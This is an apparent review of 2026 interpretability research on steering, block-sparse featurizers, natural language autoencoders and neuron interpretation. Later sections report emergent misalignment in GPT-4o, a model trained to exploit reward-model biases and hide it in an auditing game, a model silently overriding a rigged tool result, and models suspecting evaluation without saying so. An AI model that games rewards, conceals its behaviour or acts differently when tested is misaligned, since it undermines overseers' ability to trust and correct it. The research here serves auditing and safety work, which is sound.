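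In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that a model has to estimate. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution, and its activations for distributions with different means lay on a curve.

The researchers then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. They computed the average activations for means of 300 and 700 and added half the difference between them. The mean moved as intended, but the predictions also became much more spread out, which they would have missed by checking only the mean. An even mixture of the two original distributions illustrates how this can happen, since its mean is also 500 but its standard deviation is 224. Moving along the curve instead kept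 the standard deviation close to 100.

Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes, which had identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. Steering along a single direction between two probes again distorted the spread. Moving gradually through a series of probes preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Steering doesn't always need to follow the curve on which a model represents a concept. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen represents numbers on a curve but compares two numbers using a single direction within it. Pushing the activations in a straight line may therefore be enough to change the outcome of a comparison.

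### Curved steering without a known scale

A trait like power-seeking has no order known in advance, as the weekdays do, so *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) learns the curves from examples with and without the trait. It uses kernel PCA, which applies PCA to products and powers of the activation's entries as well as the entries themselves. The method maps an activation into this new space, adds a fixed direction there, and maps the result back. A straight step in the new space becomes a curved step in the original space, with a size and direction that depend on the starting point. The method then restores the part of the activation that the mapping lost.

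The researchers compared this with adding a mean difference in two small models. The first four rows of the table show the largest rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The other rows show the rise in a language model's rating of the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
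|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. The paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is therefore too strong, at least for open-ended text. The largest gain, for corrigibility in Phi, is hard to interpret because linear steering barely affected any of the four behaviours in that model. A poor choice of layer or strength may explain this.

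On synthetic spheres with controlled curvature, the two methods performed similarly at low curvature and Curveball did better at high curvature. It is less clear that curvature explains the results in the language models. Raval and colleagues report high ratios of curved to straight distance there, but they measure the straight distance in a compressed space learned by another network. A difference in scale between that space and the activations can also produce a high ratio. If the map from one to the other were flat but doubled every length, the ratio would be 2.

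### Straight concepts that overlap

Steering could be unreliable even if every concept is a straight direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this unreliability to overlap between concepts. For each prompt, they consider the difference between the current activation and one that would express the target concept in fluent text. This difference is the sum of changes in many concepts, and it forms the axis of an imagined cylinder around the prompt.

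A steering vector averaged over many examples never points exactly along this axis. Its component perpendicular to the axis may strengthen the target concept or mostly change other concepts, depending on its angle around the cylinder. Gao and colleagues use the term "sensitive sectors" for the ranges of angles where it strengthens the target concept.

They also prove that the axis isn't enough to predict these sectors. For the three directions in a plane from the first section, which are 120 degrees apart, a₁ + a₂ = −a₃, so the same change in activation can come from raising features 1 and 2 equally or from lowering feature 3. Two prompts can therefore have the same axis but respond differently to the same push.

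The researchers tested this on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. The gain in coherence is unsurprising, because shrinking one part makes the whole vector smaller. They also compared pairs of prompts and found that prompts with similar axes did not tend to show the concept at similar strengths (a correlation of −0.034).

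The theory predicts the lack of correlation, but curved representations or noisy measurements could also produce it. The theory is also hard to refute, because its decisive quantity can't be predicted. Still, unlike curvature, it explains why steering can fail even for a narrow topic that doesn't lie on any obvious scale. It also fits Braun's finding that geometry predicts which behaviours are steerable, because differences between prompts can average out over a whole dataset. Both explanations may be partly right. Following a curve would help with long steps on a scale, but it wouldn't remove the overlap with other concepts.

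### What a latent responds to and what it does

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has a fixed atom, so switching the latent off always changes the activation along the same line. But later layers process that change differently depending on the rest of the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the final effect varies.

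One study examined three autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. For each selected latent, the researchers took up to 64 prompts on which it was active and reconstructed the activation with and without that latent. They then compared the resulting logits, the model's scores for every possible next token before conversion to probabilities. If a latent always has the same effect, the differences in logits should all point in one direction.

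The comparison covers two groups of latents. The first came from a task about which country a city is in, where a latent might represent a fixed fact. The second came from copying, rule-following and translation tasks, where a latent might support an operation whose result depends on the prompt. The table omits latents from the first group with fewer than eight usable prompts.

| Latents | Number | One consistent direction |
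|---|---|---|
| City and country, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| City and country, TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| City and country, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |
| Copying, rules and translation, all three | 239 | 3 |

Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% of the city latents had effects that fell into a few directions. The effects of nearly all the other latents, in both groups, had no clear pattern.

The latents can still be important. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words in a list and output the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine TopK latents together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18% on examples the model had answered correctly, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. A latent that helps with copying has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output must vary with the prompt.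 An accurate description of when it fires, such as "repeated sequences", isn't enough to predict which words it will make more likely.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that a latent can be interpretable and causally relevant without providing a stable direction for steering. But their measure is strict, because it compares the latent's effects on the scores of all words in the vocabulary. Suppose a latent raises the score of "France" by 1 on every prompt, and also changes the scores of other words by a vector of length 3 whose direction is unrelated from one prompt to the next. The cosine between its effects on two prompts would be only about 0.1, even though it always promotes "France".

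Many of the city latents also probably have little to do with countries, since the selection procedure picked 12,900 latents from the ReLU autoencoder, about a fifth of its dictionary. The researchers didn't score how well the latents' written descriptions matched their effects. They didn't apply the same measure to mean differences either, so it is unclear whether latents are less consistent than other directions.

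## Methods whose unit is a subspace

When a sparse autoencoder spreads a circle over many latents, researchers have to work out afterwards which latents belong together. Several newer methods build the grouping into training. Their unit is a small group of directions that switches on or off as a whole, so one unit could represent an entire circle.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such a group a block, and their methods block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). An activation is again a sum,

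x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G, with only a few of the z's different from zero,

but each z_g is now a list of b coordinates, and D_g is a set of b directions that span the block's subspace. With b = 1 this is a sparse autoencoder whose strengths can be negative.

Fel and colleagues derive the design from assumptions about the data. They start from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed, and add that each manifold lies in a b-dimensional subspace. They assume that each block is active with probability π and that the coordinates of an active block are uniformly distributed in a ball of volume V. The activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each direction.

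The most probable coordinates for a given activation x then follow from Bayes' rule. An inactive block contributes log(1 − π) to the log probability and an active one contributes log(π/V), wherever in the ball its coordinates lie. The noise contributes −|x − x̂|²/2σ², where x̂ is the reconstruction. Multiplying everything by −σ² and dropping constants leaves

½|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π).

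The penalty for activating a block is fixed, regardless of the position inside it. This removes the incentive to tile a circle that the L1 penalty created. The derivation determines the form of the penalty better than its size, since V depends on the units used for the coordinates. The derivation also describes a filled ball, while a circle occupies only the rim of a disc. The penalty is therefore matched to flat subspaces, and researchers still have to find any curve inside a block.

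### Three variants without ReLU

Minimising this expression exactly would require searching through combinations of blocks, which is too slow. Fel and colleagues tried three approximations:

- **Vanilla.** A linear encoder computes all the coordinates, and the method keeps the k blocks with the largest norm |z_g|, the length of the coordinate list. The encoder and decoder are separate.
- **Grassmannian.** This also keeps the k largest blocks, but the directions within a block have length 1 and are at right angles. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, multiplied by one learned scale.
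- **Group Lasso.** Each block has a threshold θ. The method drops blocks with a norm below θ and multiplies the coordinates of the others by 1 − θ/|z_g|. The training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the norms.

For example, a block with coordinates (3, 4) has norm 5. With θ = 1, Group Lasso shrinks it to (2.4, 3.2), which has norm 4 and points in the same direction. Subtracting 1 from each coordinate, as an L1 penalty would, gives (2, 3), which points slightly closer to the second axis. If the block represented weekdays as points on a circle, this change in direction would shift the day.

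None of the variants applies a ReLU to the coordinates, because that would limit a block with two perpendicular directions to a quarter of its plane.

A block's norm shows how strongly the concept is present, and its coordinates show where on the concept's shape the activation lies. For a block that holds the weekday circle, a large norm would mean that the text mentions a weekday, and the angle would show which one. The block's individual axes have no meaning, because rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor the norm. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to each block's contributions and, for images, display the first three components as red, green and blue.

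The norm is a less reliable sign that a concept is present when the concept's shape passes through zero. On a temperature scale centred on zero, mild weather would have a norm close to zero, so the block might not fire.

### Synthetic mixtures

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half were single directions and half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each activation was the sum of four of these features. The features' ambient dimensions add up to almost twice the available 128, so this test involves superposition, unlike the benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues.

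For each feature, the researchers found the block that best predicted when it was present and measured how much of the feature's contribution that block reconstructed. The three variants averaged an R² of 0.93 to 0.97. A TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many atoms per feature as the feature had ambient dimensions. Its strengths could also be negative, so it didn't have the handicap that affected earlier capture tests. However, the data matched the BSF's assumptions exactly, and the scores are from each method's best settings.

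In August 2026, Jerpelea and Ananthram (*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*) ran an independent test on a similar collection of shapes, using Grassmannian BSFs with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, raw atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Autoencoder, atoms grouped after training (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
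| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF still scores higher after the autoencoder's atoms are grouped, but by much less. Its main advantage is that it handles correlated features, which can cause errors when atoms are grouped by firing statistics. The score is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 in the original paper, perhaps because Jerpelea and Ananthram used one fixed setting instead of the best of many.

The missing part comes mostly from features that split across two blocks. Every feature fit in a single block in at least one of ten training runs, but many split in other runs. Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't help, and with eight active blocks every feature split. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape instead of tiling it. They started learning the feature at about the same time and then diverged. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand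 why.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, stops two blocks with overlapping subspaces from being active on the same input, and eventually the more successful block keeps the feature. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90 on correlated data. They also tried combining blocks of one, two and three dimensions so that each feature could have a block of the right size, but all four ways they tried of selecting blocks failed. The loss also doesn't prevent the opposite of splitting. With blocks of a single size, up to three unrelated straight features shared one three-dimensional block.

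### Counting bits

Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction quality can't be used to choose the best block size. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. The total consists of the bits that encode which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits that encode the dictionary.

Blocks should most reduce the first part, the number of bits needed to specify the support. Choosing k active blocks out of G takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. An autoencoder with the same number of directions, and as many of them active, must choose kb latents out of Gb.

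| Blocks (G) | Block size (b) | Active blocks (k) | Support cost, blocks | Support cost, single latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | log₂ 28 = 4.8 bits | log₂ 1,820 = 10.8 bits |
| 4,096 | 3 | 16 | 148 bits | 449 bits |

The extra bits let an autoencoder combine any latents. Blocks save bits overall only if the directions in a block tend to be active together.

The researchers applied this to DINOv3, an image model from Meta that turns each patch of an image into an activation. To decide how accurate the transmission should be, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely and measured how well linear probes performed. Classification and segmentation got only slightly worse down to an R² of about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. At 0.8, Grassmannian BSFs gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the Vanilla variant, the best size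 was one to three, so in some settings single directions were best.

The published curves compare block sizes at a fixed number of blocks and active blocks. The autoencoder at b = 1 therefore needs as many bits as the BSFs to specify which blocks are active, but has only a fraction of their directions. Its longer description must come from the other parts of the total. A fairer comparison would match the number of directions, for example 4,096 blocks of size 4 with eight active against 16,384 single latents with 32 active. Fel and colleagues trained models of both kinds, so the data for this comparison exist. They note that the minima are shallow and trust the general trend more than any particular block size.

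### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block doesn't have to use all its dimensions. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun measured how many a block uses with the stable rank, which is 1 if the block's coordinates vary along one direction only and b if they vary equally in all b directions. On DINOv3, the average levelled off at about 3, even for blocks of 16 dimensions. They concluded that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, and suggested that this may be because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

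This conclusion depends heavily on the measure. The largest directions dominate the stable rank, while the effective rank, which the paper also reports, gives more weight to the smaller ones. By effective rank, Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of size 16 used about ten dimensions. Group Lasso blocks used about three, but this variant tends to concentrate each block on a few directions.

Three unrelated one-dimensional features merged into one block can give a stable rank of 3, just as one three-dimensional concept can. The separability and mixture indices that Engels and colleagues applied to weekday features could help tell these cases apart. For now, the result shows that blocks trained on DINOv3 usually vary in more than one direction, but not that concepts do.

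### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Curve detection in InceptionV1, which researchers have studied since 2020, is the best example of what a block can add. Cammarata and others found that each curve neuron responds to its own range of orientations, with gaps between the ranges. In 2024, Gorton found sparse autoencoder latents that filled most of the gaps, but each latent still covered only a narrow range.

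Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with blocks of 16 dimensions and found one block that stays active as a curve turns through all 360 degrees. They split the block's response into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three harmonics held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. Each harmonic takes up a two-dimensional plane, so the block uses at least six dimensions to represent a single variable, the angle.

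The second harmonic is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Earlier work observed that some curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations, perhaps because they depend on the second harmonic.

The researchers also fed the block an artificial input containing only the first harmonic plus noise. The second and third harmonics then each held 0.04% of the variance, compared with 26% and 17% in the network's own response, so neither the block nor the noise had created them. But any representation in which similarity falls off quickly with distance should have higher harmonics, as in the weekday calculation earlier, so these need not be separate features. The researchers didn't test how removing one of them affects the network's output.

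### Light, shadow and pretzels

On DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for blocks that follow the lighting of a scene. They rendered twelve 3D objects while moving the sun around and above them, and ranked the blocks by how closely each tracked the light. One block followed the brightness and another the amount of shadow, and both responded on all twelve objects. The norm of the brightness block rose and fell with the brightness, so here the norm measured the amount of the concept and not just its presence.

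Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single latents did. This comparison favours blocks, because the researchers used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block, whereas a single latent has only one direction.

To test control, they trained a BSF on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates images from text. One block represented pretzels. They prompted the model for a pretzel and held this block at a chosen point during four generation steps. Different points gave pretzels with different twists and braids. They also fitted a grid of points to the cloud of activations in a block and generated an image at each grid point. For hats, the brim, crown and angle changed gradually across the grid, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning. The evidence consists of example images, which show that position within a block matters but not how much better this works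 than steering with several latents at once.

### Regions, experts and quadratic latents

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) is an older statistical model that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied to language models. It divides activation space into regions. Each region has a centre μ and a few local directions W, and an activation in that region is

x = μ + Wz + noise.

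Unlike a BSF, an MFA treats each activation as coming from one region, not from a sum of several. Suppose a model stores weekdays in the first two dimensions and months in the next two, and represents "a Tuesday in March" as (1, 0, 1, 0). A weekday region can supply (1, 0, 0, 0) and a month region (0, 0, 1, 0). When an MFA gives weight to both regions, it averages them with weights that add up to 1, so equal weights produce (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). No such average equals (1, 0, 1, 0), so the MFA, like SpaDE's landmarks, has trouble with concepts that occur together.

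The MFA scored 0.38 on the synthetic mixtures of Fel and colleagues. When they summed the contributions of its learned subspaces instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88. The MFA had therefore found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way for these data. This result doesn't show whether real activations are more like sums or more like regions.

Fel and colleagues also tested SMixAE, which passes an activation through many small "expert" networks with low-dimensional outputs and keeps the experts with the largest outputs. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after the researchers allowed signed coordinates and selected experts separately for each activation.

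Bilinear autoencoders replace linear latents with quadratic functions of the activation, such as the product of two dot products. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) shows that combinations of these latents can pick out cones and paraboloids. For example, x₁² + x₂² is constant around a circle, which is not true of any single linear latent. However, the quadratic latents can't distinguish x from −x. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that a version with a sparse set of combinations finds low-dimensional shapes in language models without grouping afterwards. The individual atoms differ between runs, but the subspace they read from is stable. The paper leaves causal tests to future work.

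*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* divides representation space into subspaces by training on the distances between neighbouring activations, and reports that many of them are interpretable.

### Steering robots

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) is the most practical test so far. It compares BSFs and autoencoders on models that turn camera images, an instruction and the robot's state into movements. Both were trained on about 50 million activations per layer. The BSFs had 21 active blocks of three dimensions, and the autoencoders had 63 active latents. Blocks of 16 dimensions had an average stable rank of about 5.3, higher than on DINOv3.

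In one experiment, researchers told a robot model to reach for one object and edited its activations to make it reach for another. They searched for a small set of units that redirected the model, then tested that set on new inputs. The score is the edit's effect as a share of the effect of replacing the full activation.

| What the edit changed | BSF: blocks (coordinates) | BSF score | Autoencoder: latents | Autoencoder score |
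|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the instruction names | 2.2 (6.5) | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Where the model sees each object | 20.4 (61) | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Where the arm should go | 1 (3) | 99.7% | 1 | 98% |

The paper calls the BSF edits to the first two more compact, which is true if one counts blocks, but they change more coordinates in every row. The autoencoder also did clearly better on the image tokens.

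The first kind of edit was then tested on a real robot, which had to put the object in a basket. The robot completed the task with the new object in 56 of 60 trials with BSF edits, compared with 45 of 60 with autoencoder edits. This is good evidence that blocks can help with steering, though it covers only three pairs of objects.

The researchers also found a block that was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. It fired on 56 of 81 labelled moments of recovery and on none of 25 successful grasps. They used it to find similar moments in the training data, then retrained the model so that it did not learn from the actions at those moments, which were about 1.4% of the total. When someone closed the gripper too early, the retrained robot took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, up from 3.1, and it still completed normal tasks. Selecting the data with a mean difference raised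 the time only to 5.0 seconds, and the best of the other methods raised it to 5.7. None of the alternatives used an autoencoder latent, so the experiment shows that the block was useful but not that its extra dimensions were the reason.

### Language models

Fel and colleagues suspect blocks are the wrong assumption for language, where features may depend on time and context in ways blocks don't capture. Other researchers have tried similar designs on language, with mixed but fairly encouraging results.

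In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained SASA on GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. SASA keeps the groups with the largest norms, like a Vanilla BSF, and adds a penalty that pushes each group to use fewer dimensions. They prove that for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses exactly one group. The proof doesn't cover several concepts at once, and Jerpelea and Ananthram's results suggest that training often splits concepts across groups.

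For GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active, to autoencoders with the same total number of directions and active coordinates.

| Measure | SASA | Best autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, all main latents silent (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
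| Automated descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Lower absorption makes sense, because using a second coordinate inside an active group doesn't increase the number of active groups, so merging "city" into "Paris" within a group doesn't make the representation any sparser. The drop in reconstruction quality is larger than it looks, because the remaining damage to the model's predictions is about four times as large (1.3% against 0.3%).

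In the test of identifying members, each method could use up to six directions, but Dalili and Mahdavi chose the autoencoder's latents for detecting the whole family. Latents that respond to particular weekdays might have told the days apart better. The family absorption scores also compare whole groups with single latents. With two directions per group instead of six, family absorption rose to 43.4%, almost as high as for the best autoencoder, while average first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

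In Mistral, the averages for the twelve months form a complete ring within one group. Where a month name was expected, removing that group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of one from 86% to 41%. In other places, adding a vector within the subspace raised it from 6% to 79%. Random vectors had almost no effect. But groups in language models can hold more than one concept. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate areas within it.

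Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with up to 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten local directions per region. On the RAVEL tests of editing facts about cities, the MFA beat autoencoders by 4 to 14 percentage points in all six comparisons. In steering, its median score was roughly double the autoencoders' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, but prompting and the supervised method ReFT-r1 did better still.

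Most of this improvement doesn't come from subspaces. The steering experiments moved activations towards the centre of a region without using its local directions. In Gemma, the centres alone did about as well on RAVEL as the full model. The local directions mattered in a different task, which tested how the language model tracks the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Without them, the score fell from 80% to 39%.

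## What the methods have contributed in practice, and their rivals

Most of the tests so far checked whether a method could recover something the researchers already knew. Sparse autoencoders have also helped explain unexpected behaviour in large commercial models, which is closer to what people want them for. Two newer approaches don't use latents. One describes an activation in words, and the other goes back to interpreting neurons.

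### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

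To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning had raised their average strength. They then added the atom of each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model's activations, limiting how strongly they added it so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents that produced the most malicious answers.

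The strongest of the ten fires on speech by morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several others fire on sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of character, including some who would give bad advice. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens the model's imitation of those characters, including the other things they tend to say.

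The evidence for this is fairly good. Adding the "toxic persona" latent made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less so. The rise in this latent's activation also separated the misaligned models from the others without error. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

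The latent's activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model's answers to the test questions showed any misalignment. Malicious answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Using the latent as an early warning was easier here than catching an unknown problem would be, because the researchers already knew which latent to watch. But when they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone reading through those 100 might have noticed them.

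Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with the autoencoder than with simpler methods, but this is an impression they did not measure. The obvious baseline is to subtract the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. The resulting direction might have worked just as well for steering and early warning, but it would have had no description and would have combined everything that changed. The latents at least separated some of the changes. Adding the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while adding a satire latent caused factual errors. Repairing the model didn't require an autoencoder, since fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the malicious answers.

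The atoms of these latents are more similar to each other than random atoms are. The ten latents could be separate features with something in common, or the autoencoder could have used them to tile one continuous range of characters. Steering with one latent at a time can't show which is true.

### Describing activations in words

Interpreting latents one by one takes a lot of work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of latents with a few paragraphs of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs an estimate of h. Training minimises

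|h − reconstructor(z)|².

Training starts with a warm-up stage. For each piece of text, Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes what a language model would probably be representing at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the two together explain 30 to 40% of the variance. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. Early runs without the warm-up sometimes ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

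The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations. The formula for GPT-4's autoencoders gives 70 to 77% for 16.8 million latents, so a few paragraphs of text can capture about as much of an activation as a very large dictionary. This comparison is rough because the models and layers differ and the NLAs work on activations rescaled to length 1.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

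### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. This is about as strong as confirmation gets in this field. A search for training examples whose prompt and answer were in different languages might also have found them, but only if someone had already thought to look for that mismatch.

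In another case, sparse autoencoders helped confirm an explanation drawn from NLA descriptions. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributed to an output. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and it outweighed a latent for the tool's result.

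NLAs also suggested that models often suspect they are being tested without saying so. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

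Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered the model away from it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. The measure therefore seems useful for comparing evaluations, but not for determining how strongly a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe, or simply asking the model afterwards, might work too.

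### An auditing game

One direct comparison with sparse autoencoders used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted fault. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

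Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setting. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In earlier research, sparse autoencoders did help when their own training text included the invented documents, so they may work partly as a way of searching that text. According to the website noqta.tn, agents with NLAs succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

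The comparison also favors the NLA because its verbalizer started as a copy of the faulty model, which had learned about the Oxford study. An autoencoder has no such knowledge, whereas the verbalizer could have named the study partly from what it had already learned. Starting it from a version of Haiku not trained on the documents would show how much came from the activations. Searching the pretraining text, a much simpler method, also worked well. Agents with search alone often found the documents almost immediately, and adding NLAs didn't help them.

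### Words and curves

NLA descriptions often contain false details. The description of a text about Korean history included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

An NLA doesn't need a separate atom for every stretch of a curved concept, because it can write "Tuesday" or "about 42 characters into the line". It may also be able to read information that no linear method can. But an exact position on a curve is the kind of specific detail that NLAs tend to get wrong.

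NLAs also can't show the shape itself, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Descriptions naming the seven days of the week would look the same whether the days formed a circle or a simplex. If we fed those descriptions to the reconstructor and its plotted outputs formed a circle, that circle might come from the reconstructor's own processing of the day names, since it started as a copy of the same model.

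NLAs also require a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, which is near the practical limit. Sparse autoencoders and probes need much less compute, so they can be run on far more text.

### The case for neurons

Much of this effort assumes that a model's own neurons are unreadable. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this assumption was a mistake. He worked on the early InceptionV1 studies that made polysemantic neurons famous, and now works at Goodfire.

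One of those studies described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which the researchers interpreted as superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, so the network wasn't storing it there. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he also thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

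His best evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with newer architectural features and the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made the neurons hard to interpret, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars. This is a good argument about InceptionV1, though it relies on human judgement of what is easy to interpret.

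Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many responses that seem unrelated come from what he calls recursive generalization. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

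He calls all this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. That is a serious weakness, because with enough effort people can find a link between almost any two things a neuron responds to. A description is therefore more convincing if it predicts something new.

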